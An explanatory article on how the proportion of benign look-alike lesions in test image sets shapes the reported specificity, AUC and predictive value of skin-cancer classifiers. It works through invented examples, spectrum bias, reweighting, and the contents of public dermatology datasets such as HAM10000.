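# Why benchmark image sets with few look-alike conditions can overstate the accuracy of diagnostic AI in dermatology

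## How a skin-cancer classifier is tested, and which benign conditions resemble cancer

Skin cancer is the most common cancer in people, and doctors find most cases by looking at the skin. They inspect a lesion (any distinct spot or growth on the skin), judge whether it is suspicious and, if so, remove tissue for a laboratory to examine. Image-recognition systems can now attempt that judgement from a photograph. Interest in them grew sharply after *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) reported a system that performed on par with dermatologists. Researchers measure such systems on a test set, a collection of images with known diagnoses, some of cancers and some of harmless (benign) conditions.

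Suppose a test set holds 100 melanomas, the deadliest of the main skin cancers, and 100 plain moles, all small, round and evenly brown. A system might catch 90 of the melanomas and clear 95 of the moles. Doctors rarely need help with plain moles, but they hesitate over large, lopsided or many-coloured ones. If 100 moles of that kind replaced the plain ones, the same system with the same settings would still catch 90 melanomas but might clear only 50 moles.

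Those numbers are invented, but real systems do perform unevenly across benign conditions. *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses* evaluated an AI model named DEXI, which diagnosed 83% of moles correctly but only 35% of benign keratosis-like lesions, harmless growths that are often rough or scaly. (The percentages count exact diagnoses, so DEXI may have mistaken some of the keratoses for other benign lesions.) A look-alike lesion is a benign lesion that resembles a skin cancer, and the number of look-alikes in a test strongly affects how hard it is.

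### The main cancers and their look-alikes

Doctors often examine skin through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens that reduces surface reflection and makes pigment and blood vessels visible. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites clinical research in which the share of melanomas detected rose from 70.5% to 82.6% when doctors added this technique, called dermoscopy, to ordinary inspection. If the diagnosis is still uncertain, a biopsy usually settles it. The doctor removes part or all of the lesion, and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope.

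Melanoma develops from melanocytes, the cells that produce the skin's pigment. It makes up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but causes about three quarters of the deaths. *Dermatoscopy of Neoplastic Skin Lesions* (Weber, Tschandl and colleagues, 2018) describes a common way to look for it. The examiner first checks for asymmetry of colour or structure, then for more specific clues such as grey or blue areas, black dots near the edge and thick lines in the pigment network.

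Moles also develop from melanocytes, and some show the same signs as melanoma. Atypical moles, which many doctors call dysplastic, can have the uneven colour and structure of an early melanoma. Combined moles contain two or more types of mole in one lesion, often a blue one within a brown one. They normally have a mixture of colours and patterns, which can make them hard to tell from melanoma. *Malignant melanoma associated with a blue naevus* describes a 35-year-old man with an irregular blue-brown patch about 5 mm across. Dermoscopy suggested a combined mole, but the blue area hid part of the brown network, and the doctors could not rule out melanoma. The patch turned out to include a melanoma.

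On the face, early melanoma can look very similar to a pigmented actinic keratosis (a sun-damaged patch that may precede cancer) or an inflamed sun spot. Weber and colleagues cite a comparison of flat facial lesions in which grey colouring was present in 85% of the malignant ones and about 60% of the others.

On palms and soles, pigment follows the skin's ridges and furrows in both moles and melanomas. Pigment along the ridges is a very specific sign of melanoma there, but one large series found it in only 38% of the melanomas. *Pattern Analysis of Benign and Malignant Atypical Melanocytic Skin Lesions* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2024) covers 471 palm and sole lesions that doctors at ten European centres had removed on suspicion of cancer. Pathologists diagnosed 94 as early melanomas and 377 as atypical moles. Specialists recognised the relevant dermoscopic patterns no better than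 trainees did. No pattern significantly separated melanomas from moles on the palms, but the series included only 36 palm lesions, too few to detect a modest difference.

Basal cell carcinoma accounts for 80–90% of skin cancers. Its best-known sign under dermoscopy is sharp, tree-like branching blood vessels, often with blue-grey clumps of pigment or a small ulcer. *Dermoscopy of Basal Cell Carcinoma Part 3* (Wojtowicz and Żychowska, 2025) lists dozens of conditions that can share these features. Branching vessels also appear in raised scars, cysts and skin-coloured moles. In one comparison of eyelid-margin lesions, a quarter of the moles had them. A scratched acne spot can have similar vessels and a yellowish centre like that of an ulcerated carcinoma. Lichenoid keratosis, a benign inflamed growth, is especially easy to mistake for basal cell carcinoma. In a series of 51 cases, doctors had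 diagnosed 53% as basal cell carcinoma before the biopsy and about 2% correctly.

Squamous cell carcinoma, the second most common skin cancer, usually forms a raised lesion that is scaly or ulcerated. Its early form, Bowen's disease, is confined to the outer layer of the skin. Scale and redness are also signs of inflammation. Kuchimanchi, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Case report*, describe three women whose thick patches of lichen planus, an inflammatory disease, were first diagnosed as squamous cell carcinoma. Even a biopsy can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Kubicki, Hansen and MacFarlane (2023), in *Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Mimickers*, report on seven women with itchy lesions of the lower leg that pathologists had read as this cancer. The doctors reconsidered each case, found another explanation and deferred surgery.

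Seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth very common in older people, can resemble all three cancers. It is waxy or warty and typically looks stuck onto the skin. Small white cysts, dark pore-like openings and a surface of ridges and fissures usually distinguish it. When irritated, though, it can resemble squamous cell carcinoma, and several variants have the blue-grey pigment of a basal cell carcinoma. Lubis and Putra (2026), in *An update on the diagnosis and treatment of seborrheic keratosis*, cite a review of 8,694 skin biopsies in which doctors had mistaken 30% of the excised seborrhoeic keratoses for a cancer other than melanoma and 3% for melanoma. Most seborrhoeic keratoses are never excised, so the share mistaken for cancer among all of them must be much lower.

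Cancers can also be mistaken for benign conditions. Wojtowicz and Żychowska cite a study of 1,089 lesions that doctors had diagnosed by eye as seborrhoeic keratosis; 5.7% were malignant. A system that learned to classify every lesion with a warty surface as benign would therefore miss some cancers.

### Scores, thresholds and accuracy measures

Most skin-cancer classifiers are convolutional neural networks, programs that pass an image through many layers of adjustable numerical filters. During training, software adjusts the filters to make the outputs match the diagnoses attached to the training images as closely as possible. The trained network then gives each new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the lesion is to be malignant.

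The classifier gives each lesion a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at or above which it flags a lesion. Suppose three melanomas score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three moles score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three melanomas but also flags one mole. Raising it to 0.65 clears every mole but misses the melanoma that scored 0.4. Any classification system involves this trade-off, as *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) explains, though a better system makes it less severe.

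Once the threshold is fixed, every lesion in the test falls into one of four groups. The counts below are an invented example.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign lesions | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| All lesions | 170 | 330 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears, here 320 of 400, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, here 90 of 170, or 53%, so almost half of the flagged lesions are benign. This value falls when cancers are rarer among the lesions tested, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

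Balanced accuracy is useful when a system has to choose among several diagnoses. It is the share of each diagnosis's images that the system classifies correctly, averaged over all the diagnoses. A system that correctly classifies 90% of melanomas, 90% of moles and 30% of seborrhoeic keratoses has a balanced accuracy of 70%, however many images of each the test contains. Simple accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, could be close to 90% for the same system if nearly all the images were of moles.

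The AUC is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against specificity at every possible threshold, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The six scores above give nine pairs of a melanoma and a mole, and the melanoma scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 0.89. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

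Of these measures, only sensitivity is calculated without the benign images. The others depend partly on the negative class, the non-cancer images that the system must distinguish from cancers.

### Where the benign images come from

Developers usually set aside part of an image collection before training and use it only for testing. They also need to keep photographs of the same lesion from appearing in both the training and test sets, or the system may recognise a lesion from training. Neither precaution makes the collection representative. Du-Harpur and colleagues point out that researchers mostly reuse existing images, and that lesions someone thought worth photographing or biopsying may not be typical.

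Each image also needs a reliable diagnosis, which for cancers nearly always means a biopsy. Benign images reach a test set by three main routes, which differ in how many look-alikes they are likely to supply.

Some benign lesions were biopsied because a doctor found them suspicious, including all 377 moles in the study by Tognetti and colleagues. The researchers also accepted only moles with some atypia under the microscope, which excluded ordinary moles. Such a set has well-founded diagnoses and a high proportion of look-alikes, but it leaves out the many benign lesions that a doctor would dismiss at a glance.

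Other lesions were never biopsied because a doctor examined them and judged them harmless. Their diagnosis rests on that judgement or on later visits at which the lesion had not changed. Reviewers differ on how much of this evidence to accept. According to *From the Cochrane Library*, a 2018 review of dermoscopy required a biopsy for every malignant lesion, but for benign lesions it required a biopsy or clinical follow-up in at least half of the participants. It accepted expert opinion for the rest, though the reviewers considered this less desirable. Lesions diagnosed without a biopsy tend to be easier to classify because they already looked harmless to a doctor, though a few may be cancers that the doctor missed.

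The third route supplies control lesions, which are benign lesions that worried no clinician and that researchers added to a study for comparison, such as an unremarkable mole photographed on the same back as a suspicious one. Control lesions help check that a system does not flag everything, and real patients have many of them. But few resemble cancer, so including many in a test set can raise specificity without any improvement on the lesions that lead to biopsies.

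Published averages often combine benign lesions that doctors found suspicious with those they did not. Nirula, Gupta and Aldridge (2026), in *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*, pooled nine studies with 26,414 benign lesions. Specificity ranged from 70% to 95%, with a pooled estimate of 82%. Doctors in these studies biopsied the lesions they found suspicious and diagnosed the others as benign by eye, so the 82% covers both groups. It does not measure how often the systems would clear a benign lesion that a dermatologist wanted to remove, which matters most for avoiding unnecessary biopsies.

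Human readers' results vary even more. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* found that dermatologists' specificity for melanoma ranged from 29% to 97% across nine studies. Differences in skill and caution probably explain some of that range but are unlikely to explain all of it, and the choice of lesions may well explain much of the rest.

### The pairings in the 2017 study

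Esteva and colleagues trained their network on almost 130,000 images covering more than 2,000 skin diseases, but their main result came from three much narrower tests, all with biopsy-confirmed images. The first test was to distinguish 65 keratinocyte carcinomas (the family that includes basal and squamous cell carcinoma) from 70 seborrhoeic keratoses. The second was to distinguish 33 melanomas from 97 moles. The third repeated the melanoma task with dermoscopic images of 71 malignant and 40 benign lesions. At least 21 dermatologists took each test and said for each image whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The network's AUC exceeded 0.91 in all three tests, and most of the dermatologists fell below its ROC curve.

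These pairings were sensible. Seborrhoeic keratosis resembles carcinoma, and someone had seen reason to biopsy the moles, so they were probably harder to classify than a random sample. But each result applies only to the pairing tested. The melanoma tests contained no seborrhoeic keratoses, and the carcinoma test contained no scars, moles or inflamed skin. The researchers also knew whether each image belonged to the pigment-cell family or the keratinocyte family, and they narrowed the network's choice by counting only its outputs for that family. A doctor facing a dark, irregular growth often has to work out the family first.

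In 2018, Weber and colleagues criticised research on automated diagnosis because it had concentrated on distinguishing moles from melanoma and "largely ignored non-melanocytic lesions", although these are a significant portion of the pigmented lesions that doctors remove.

Esteva and colleagues also tested the network on a broader task, sorting images into nine groups of disease. It was right 55.4% of the time, and two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0%. The gap between 0.91 and 55% doesn't measure the effect of look-alikes, because the two figures are on different scales, random guessing among nine groups would be right only 11% of the time, and many of the images had a dermatologist's label without a biopsy. A more direct hint of that effect is that the network did slightly worse on the dermoscopic melanoma images than on the ordinary photographs, even though dermoscopy generally makes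 melanoma easier to recognise. Esteva and colleagues attributed the drop to the difficulty of the particular test images.

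## How the mix of benign lesions enters each accuracy figure

The network in the 2017 study would probably have had different AUCs if it had been tested on different benign images. The size of the change depends on how well the system handles each kind of benign lesion and how many of each kind the test contains. For specificity and AUC, a short calculation gives the exact change from these two factors.

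### Specificity and AUC as weighted averages

In a hypothetical example, a system uses one fixed threshold and performs unevenly across three benign classes. Two test sets contain these classes in different proportions. One, the everyday mix, represents the spots people might show a family doctor. The other, the referral mix, represents what a specialist might see after other doctors have screened out most of the plainly harmless lesions.

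| Benign class | Specificity | AUC against cancers | Share of everyday mix | Share of referral mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moles | 95% | 0.98 | 80% | 20% |
| Seborrhoeic keratoses | 80% | 0.92 | 15% | 30% |
| Atypical moles | 45% | 0.78 | 5% | 50% |

In the everyday mix, the 2,000 benign lesions are 1,600 ordinary moles, 300 seborrhoeic keratoses and 100 atypical moles. The system clears 1,520 of the ordinary moles, 240 of the keratoses and 45 of the atypical moles, or 1,805 in all, so its specificity is 90%. In the referral mix, the 2,000 lesions are 400 ordinary moles, 600 keratoses and 1,000 atypical moles. With the same software and threshold, the system clears 380 of the ordinary moles, 480 of the keratoses and 450 of the atypical moles, or 1,310 in all, so its specificity is 66%.

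The general rule comes from dividing each of those counts by the total. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of each class among the benign lesions, and Sp₁, Sp₂ and so on are the specificities within each class, then:

Overall specificity = w₁ × Sp₁ + w₂ × Sp₂ + w₃ × Sp₃ + …

The rule holds whenever every benign lesion belongs to exactly one class and the threshold doesn't change. Overall specificity can therefore fall anywhere between that of the worst class and that of the best, here 45% and 95%, depending only on the choice of images. Moving ten percentage points of the mix from ordinary to atypical moles lowers this system's specificity by five points. Atypical moles make up only 5% of the everyday mix but account for 55 of its 195 false alarms.

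AUC follows the same rule, but it is calculated over pairs of lesions. Adding 100 cancers to the everyday mix gives 200,000 pairs of one cancer and one benign lesion. The cancer scores higher in 98% of the 160,000 pairs with an ordinary mole, 92% of the 30,000 pairs with a keratosis and 78% of the 10,000 pairs with an atypical mole. That is 192,200 pairs in total, an AUC of 0.96. The same calculation for the referral mix gives 0.86.

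Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proved the general statement while studying scores of the kind that courts and lenders use. Their groups were categories such as race and sex, but the algebra is the same for diagnoses. Draw a benign lesion at random. The chance that it belongs to a given class is that class's share of the benign lesions, and the chance that a random cancer outscores it is then the AUC against that class. Adding up over the classes gives:

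Overall AUC = w₁ × AUC₁ + w₂ × AUC₂ + w₃ × AUC₃ + …

This formula requires the same group of cancers in every comparison. It fails if researchers also split the cancers, for example by clinic, and average the clinics' AUCs. Suppose one clinic has a melanoma scoring 0.9 and a mole scoring 0.7, while a second has a melanoma scoring 0.5 and a mole scoring 0.3. Each clinic's AUC is 1, but the pooled AUC is 0.75 because the second clinic's melanoma scores below the first clinic's mole. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns of this problem, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the full formula for two groups, which has two extra terms for pairs that take one case from each group.

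### Measures that respond differently

Sensitivity is calculated from the cancers alone, so replacing all the benign lesions does not change it. If the invented system catches 95% of cancers in the everyday mix, it also catches 95% in the referral mix.

The exception is when someone uses the benign images to choose the threshold. A developer who sees specificity drop to 66% might raise the threshold until it returns to 90%, and the system would then miss more cancers. A common rule called Youden's J selects the threshold that gives the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a harder set of benign lesions can also change the threshold and therefore the sensitivity. A study that reports stable specificity across two test sets may therefore have changed the threshold between them and lost sensitivity.

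Balanced accuracy gives every diagnosis equal weight, so each diagnosis's share of the mix doesn't affect it. Suppose the system diagnoses 95% of melanomas correctly and, for simplicity, that the specificities in the table are also the percentages of each benign class it diagnoses correctly. Its balanced accuracy is then 79% in both mixes. But balanced accuracy still depends on which diagnoses the test includes, and it rises to 90% if the researchers leave out atypical moles. It also depends on how difficult the examples of each diagnosis are.

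### Prevalence is a separate matter

Positive predictive value depends on the benign mix through specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of lesions that are cancers. In a set of 2,000 lesions, 5% of them cancers, a system with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the 100 cancers. In the everyday mix it also flags about 185 of the 1,900 benign lesions, so 34% of the lesions it flags are cancers. In the referral mix it flags about 655 benign lesions, and the share falls to 13%.

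Many test sets contain far more than 5% cancers. The table below shows the positive predictive value at two levels of prevalence.

| | 5% of lesions are cancer | 50% of lesions are cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday mix (specificity 90%) | 34% | 91% |
| Referral mix (specificity 66%) | 13% | 73% |

Prevalence changes across each row, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Moving down a column changes the benign mix, which lowers specificity and therefore the predictive value. If a paper reports a predictive value of 91% from a test set in which half the lesions are cancers, few clinics could reproduce that figure, even with exactly the same kinds of benign lesions.

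*Answer or Defer?* (2026) isolates the effect of prevalence in AI models that answer yes-or-no questions about brain MRI images. The researchers kept each model's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changed only the weight of the positive images. One model's "yes" answers were wrong 17% of the time when 70% of the images were positive, and 81% of the time when 10% were. The paper calls the share of positive images the "case mix," a term other authors may use differently.

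Reviews of dermatology AI sometimes confuse the two ideas. In *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026) note that melanomas make up 30–50% of most test sets for neural networks but typically only 2–5% of the lesions that dermatologists assess. They conclude that the high share substantially inflates estimates of sensitivity. A high share cannot inflate sensitivity by itself, because a system that flags 95 of 100 melanomas will flag about 950 of 1,000 similar ones. The reviewers are right that predictive value may be lower in a clinic. Sensitivity in those test sets may well be too high, but the cause would have to be the kind of melanomas chosen or how the threshold was set.

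The mix of negative cases can change accuracy even when prevalence stays the same, as a study of emergency CT scans shows. In *Beyond Calibration*, Raythatha, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models that look for bowel injury after abdominal trauma. They compared 50 patients with a normal abdomen to 58 with damage to the liver, spleen or kidney, which can produce similar signs such as free fluid. No patient in either group had a bowel injury, so prevalence was zero in both. Specificity was 84–100% in the patients with a normal abdomen and 33–88% in those with other injuries. Individual models dropped by 12 to 51 percentage points.

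The sizes of those drops need careful interpretation. The researchers took the 50 normal patients from the training data, which may have given several models an unfair advantage on them. MedCLIP, which was not trained on that data, still fell from 84% to 33%. The model with the smallest drop caught only 41% of the bowel injuries, and a model that rarely flags injuries will also raise few false alarms. The groups were also small. Even so, MedCLIP's 51-point drop is hard to explain without the look-alike injuries.

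In practice, accuracy and prevalence often change together. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant association between the two in about one in three. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for every one-point rise in prevalence. This is probably because places with more disease also see different healthy people. A hospital clinic has more cancers per hundred patients than a family practice, and its cancer-free patients were referred by another doctor who was worried about something.

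Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated why this happens, using a disease defined as having a trait such as blood sugar above a cut-off, and a test that measures the trait with some error. The test errs most often on people whose true value is close to the cut-off. With 20% of people diseased and the population spread along a single bell curve, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the population instead formed two well-separated groups, with the same 20% diseased, the figures were 98% and 99%. Skin lesions don't fall on a single scale like this, and a seborrhoeic keratosis is not a mild form of melanoma. But an irritated, dark keratosis can be close to melanoma in the features that a classifier uses, and it causes errors for much the same reason.

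### Easy cancers raise sensitivity

The mix of cancers affects sensitivity just as the mix of benign lesions affects specificity. Suppose a system flags 99% of large, advanced melanomas and 80% of small, early ones. If advanced tumours make up three quarters of the melanomas in a test, its sensitivity is 94%. In a clinic where they make up one fifth, it is 84%. The additional missed melanomas are early ones, for which a computer's help would benefit the patient most.

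Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a pregnancy test. At an antenatal clinic, most of the women are well into pregnancy, and the rest are mainly friends and relatives who are very unlikely to be pregnant. A test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, researchers report this kind of variation much less often for sensitivity than for specificity.

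AUC depends on both the cancers and the benign lesions in the test set, because it is calculated from pairs containing one of each. A test set of advanced tumours and plain moles would give a high AUC because both groups are easy to classify, and the single figure would not show how much each contributed.

Correcting for prevalence cannot make up for a poor choice of study patients. In another example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, so the doctor calculates that a positive result would be right 78% of the time. A second report tested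 the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At the same 10% prevalence, a positive result would then be right only half the time.

### When the test contains only biopsied lesions

A test set can also be too hard for its intended use. A set of only biopsied lesions leaves out the plainly harmless ones, so specificity measured on it understates the system's specificity in the general public. If someone took the invented system's 66% from the referral mix as its specificity for everyday spots, they would expect a false alarm rate of nearly 35% instead of just under 10%.

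Cervical smear tests show how the accuracy of one test can differ between two populations. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reanalysed smear tests from 1,781 women. Of these, 1,320 had come for routine screening, and 461 had come to a referral clinic because earlier smears looked abnormal. All the women had their cervix examined, with a biopsy if the doctor saw anything suspicious. The smear's specificity was 94% in the screening group and 60% in the referral group, so a researcher who had only the referral patients would have badly underestimated how often the test correctly clears healthy women at a routine visit. Sensitivity was higher in the referral group, at 93% compared with 70% in the screening group.

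Part of that difference came from the people reading the smears, who in routine work knew the woman's history and the setting. When pathologists reread the same smears without that information and settled disagreements by consensus, specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in referral, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 15. The remaining 15 points are consistent with the idea that women with earlier abnormal smears have more cells that resemble disease. The other 19 were probably due in large part to readers expecting to find disease, though the second reading was also more thorough.

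The rise in sensitivity at the referral clinic points to another problem with test sets that include only biopsied lesions. Clinicians may not biopsy a melanoma that looks harmless, which would leave it out of the set. Such a set can overstate sensitivity while also understating specificity.

The relevant specificity depends on how the system will be used. People will use a phone app on every sort of spot, so the app needs a figure from the everyday mix. A dermatologist who wants a second opinion before cutting will show the system only lesions that already look suspicious, and needs the figure from the referral mix. A company that sells one product for both purposes needs results from both mixes.

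The app's higher specificity does not guarantee that its alarms are correct more often. Suppose one in 200 spots photographed with the app is a cancer, compared with one in five of the lesions the dermatologist is considering removing. With 95% sensitivity in both settings, about 5% of the app's alarms would be correct, compared with 41% in the clinic. Although the app's benign lesions are easier to classify, cancers are so rare among its images that false alarms far outnumber true ones.

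### Reweighting results to a clinic's own mix

Overall specificity is a weighted average, so a reader who has the specificity for each benign class can replace the weights. A clinic would count the benign lesions it sees in each class, multiply each class's share by its published specificity, and add the products. The same method works for AUC if the paper reports an AUC against each class. To calculate predictive value, the clinic also needs its own prevalence.

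Anyone with the individual images can do this by weighting each one by its class's share in the clinic divided by that class's share in the test. Converting the referral mix to the everyday mix means counting each ordinary mole four times, each keratosis as a half and each atypical mole as a tenth. The weighted specificity is 90%, as expected. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because any chance error among the few ordinary moles also counts four times.

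A single overall specificity is weighted by the test set's mix of benign lesions, and readers cannot remove that weighting without the results for each class, which many papers do not report. Willis (2008) complains in *Spectrum bias* that studies tend to give weighted averages across broad populations, which may be inaccurate for a particular patient's subgroup.

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) formally states two conditions that reweighting also requires. First, every kind of case in the target population must occur in the test set. If the test set contains no scars, reweighting cannot show how the system handles them. Second, within each group, the images must look the same in the test set and the target population. A clinic with different cameras could break this condition even if its mix of diagnoses matched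 the test set exactly.

Grouping lesions by diagnosis alone is often too coarse to meet the second condition. Suppose half the seborrhoeic keratoses in the invented test are typical and half are irritated or darkly pigmented, and the system correctly calls benign 96% of the typical ones and 64% of the others, which gives the 80% in the table. Specificity for keratoses would then be 94% in a family practice where 95% of them are typical, and 67% in a specialist clinic where only 10% are. Both would get the wrong answer if they put 80% into the formula, even if they had counted their keratoses correctly.

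In image sets built from biopsies, most keratoses are ones that somebody found suspicious, so average accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on keratoses that are never biopsied. The remedy is to split the classes further, for instance by whether a doctor had wanted a biopsy, and to publish results for each group. Each split leaves fewer images per group, however, which limits how far researchers can divide the classes.

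Wang and colleagues show that groups need not be based on diagnosis. For patients who had been in hospital before, they used earlier discharge notes to estimate the risk of a given finding on the next chest X-ray. They then paired each X-ray that had the finding with one that lacked it, from a patient at nearly the same estimated risk. Positives were scarce, so matching kept almost all of them and mainly changed the negative class, by discarding mostly low-risk images. The model's performance fell substantially. A gentler method, which reweighted the images to remove the link between risk and diagnosis, caused a smaller drop.

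The result has two possible explanations, and the researchers could not determine which was right. X-rays of high-risk patients without the finding may look more like X-rays with it, because these patients have other illnesses. Or the model may have been using general signs of poor health as a shortcut, which stops working once both groups are equally ill. Look-alikes explain the loss only in the first case. The same uncertainty can affect a skin-cancer test if, for example, the suspicious lesions and the plain moles come from patients of very different ages.

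### How diagnostic medicine came to the idea

The view that a test has the same sensitivity and specificity wherever doctors use it goes back at least to Ledley and Lusted, early writers on the logic of diagnosis. As *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* recounts, they thought the two figures depended on the biology of the disease and not on the population tested. This assumption lets a doctor combine both figures from a published study with the local prevalence to calculate the chance of disease.

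The best-known challenge came from Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), whose *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* examined why many tests introduced with high hopes later proved worthless. One reason was that researchers had studied too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, which could make a test look better than it was at confirming the disease and at excluding it. The other was that the person interpreting the test sometimes knew the diagnosis, or the person making the diagnosis knew the test result. Their examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

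Two decades later, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the size of the problem by comparing designs across 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Some studies had tested patients from a clinical population. Others used a case-control design, in which researchers recruit people known to have the disease and a separate group of controls. The diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high in the case-control studies as in the clinical-population studies (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

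The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A threefold rise is large, equivalent at 90% sensitivity to raising specificity from 75% to 90%. The estimate from Lijmer and colleagues covers many kinds of test and combines the effects of sicker patients and healthier controls, so it cannot be used to correct the accuracy figures of skin-cancer classifiers. It does show that the inflation was common and substantial long before image-recognition systems. A test set that pairs known melanomas with a separately collected batch of moles has essentially the same design.

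Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, argue that such restricted groups can be an advantage in early testing. A classifier that cannot separate advanced melanomas from plain moles is not worth testing further. But when a study is meant to judge overall clinical performance, they say, the cases and controls should closely resemble the patients doctors would test in practice.

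Researchers have also disagreed about what to call the phenomenon. "Spectrum bias" became the usual name after 1978, but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because performance naturally varies between groups of people. Elie and Coste use both terms, following Goehring and colleagues. They call it an effect when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and a bias when the difference also changes how far a result should shift a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease. In their routine smear readings, age had an effect but caused no bias in this sense, because sensitivity and specificity varied with age but how far a positive or negative result should shift the estimate did not, once they had allowed for other factors.

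By that definition, the invented skin-cancer system shows spectrum bias as well as a spectrum effect. An alarm multiplies the odds of cancer by almost 10 in the everyday mix and by less than 3 in the referral mix. A dermatologist who applied the everyday figure to referred patients would trust the alarm far too much.

Most people use "bias" more loosely, for a study that gives the wrong answer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains the case for "effect", which is that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. Its example is a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which measured accuracy (presumably as an odds ratio) was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. A hospital could fairly quote the higher figure to a woman with a painful, misshapen implant, but would mislead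 a woman who had come for a routine check if it quoted her the same figure.

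## What the public image sets contain

Many accuracy figures for skin-cancer classifiers come from a few public image sets, so the benign lesions in those sets determine which patients the figures apply to. Several of these sets are linked to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of academic and industry groups that runs a public image archive and regular competitions.

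The best-known public set, HAM10000 (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018), combines dermoscopic images from Vienna and Queensland. BCN20000 (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) contains images from a Barcelona hospital. SLICE-3D (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), the training set for ISIC's 2024 competition, contains small crops from whole-body photographs. MILK10k (2025) pairs a close-up with a dermoscopic image of each lesion.

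The other two sets contain ordinary photographs. Those in PAD-UFES-20 were taken with smartphones in Brazil, and Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) count the set's biopsied lesions in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. Those in Fitzpatrick17k come from two online atlases of skin disease. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) audited that set in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, and Mexia Diaz, Greenway and Manescu (2026) give counts for some of its conditions in *LesionTABE*.

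| Image set | Size | Diagnoses | Benign content | Basis of benign labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 10,015 images | 7 groups | Moles 67%, benign keratoses 11%, blood-vessel lesions 1.4%, dermatofibromas 1.1% | Biopsy, follow-up, agreement of two experts, or microscopy of living skin | Tschandl and colleagues |
| BCN20000 | 18,946 images | 8 groups, plus "unknown" in the test images | Moles 34%, benign keratoses 9%, dermatofibromas 1%, blood-vessel lesions 1% (training images) | Biopsy, follow-up, diagnosis by two dermatologists, or microscopy of living skin | Hernández-Pérez and colleagues |
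| ISIC 2024 | 401,059 crops | Benign, malignant or indeterminate; few specific diagnoses | 99.9% benign, nearly all with no specific diagnosis | A dermatologist saw no need for a biopsy; pathology for a few hundred | Kurtansky and colleagues |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 2,298 photographs | 6 | Moles, seborrhoeic keratoses and actinic keratoses, together 29% of one biopsied selection | Biopsy for some, dermatologists' diagnosis for others | Raumanns and colleagues |
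| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 photographs | 114 | Psoriasis about 4%, eczema about 3%, many other conditions | The atlas's own label, unconfirmed | Abhishek and colleagues; Mexia Diaz and colleagues |
| MILK10k | 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions | 48, in 11 groups | Moles, keratoses, inflammatory and infectious conditions, others | Biopsy or removal for 95.7% of all lesions | *MILK10k* |

### The moles in HAM10000

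HAM10000 contains 6,705 images of moles and 1,113 of melanomas. Another 1,099 show benign keratoses, a group that combines seborrhoeic keratosis, flat sun spots and lichenoid keratosis. The rest are 514 images of basal cell carcinomas, 327 of actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease, 142 of blood-vessel lesions and 115 of dermatofibromas, which are small, benign growths.

These seven groups cover more than 95% of the pigmented lesions that doctors saw at the two sites. Tschandl and colleagues left out non-pigmented lesions and lesions under nails or on mucous membranes. HAM10000 also has no category for scars or for inflammatory diseases such as eczema and psoriasis, so a test on it cannot show whether a system mistakes inflamed skin for squamous cell carcinoma.

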